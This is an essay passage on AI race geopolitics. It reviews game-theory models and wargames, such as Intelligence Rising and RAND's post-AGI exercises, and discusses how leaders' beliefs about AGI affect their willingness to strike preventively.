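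The weakness of all these models is that the modeller chooses the payoffs. They show that shared danger can make cooperation rational, but not whether Chinese and American leaders think the danger is large enough to justify cooperating. Like the bargaining models, they leave out companies and third countries.

### Players in a room

Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, uses human players instead of a model's payoffs. Typically, four teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves as falling behind sometimes take military action to keep the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers say concern about such action has grown over time.

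That seems to be evidence against the RAND finding, because these players are trying to prevent a monopoly. It shows that people who accept that a technology would be decisive can find an attack reasonable. But the game is about transformative AI, so its players take seriously a possibility that many real officials may still doubt. They also risk nothing by starting a war, and may be curious to see what happens.

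RAND has run a series of exercises on the period just after AGI appears. In the format Predd describes in *Infinite Potential*, participants play senior officials who meet to advise an American president. The scenarios include a robot insurgency and a cyber surprise. Girven, writing in a RAND newsletter, describes the exercises as a way to get structured feedback on a policy field that is still largely speculative.

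One of the scenarios, Two Moonshots, bears on how leaders respond to a sudden shift in power. In their *Infinite Potential* report on it, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

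The participants were Americans advising an imaginary American president, so the exercise can't show how Chinese leaders would react. A few groups of experts are also too small a sample for estimating how often anyone would choose war. The exercise is more useful for showing that people with the same information can reach different conclusions because they define a word differently. Its results are consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that the danger comes largely from what leaders believe about AGI.

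The aggressive response would also have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. In 1964, under those procedures, officials had more than a year to study an attack on China's nuclear programme, which gave a State Department planner time to argue that it wasn't worth the risk. Leaders who believed that a rival would complete recursion within weeks might act before anyone could make a similar argument.
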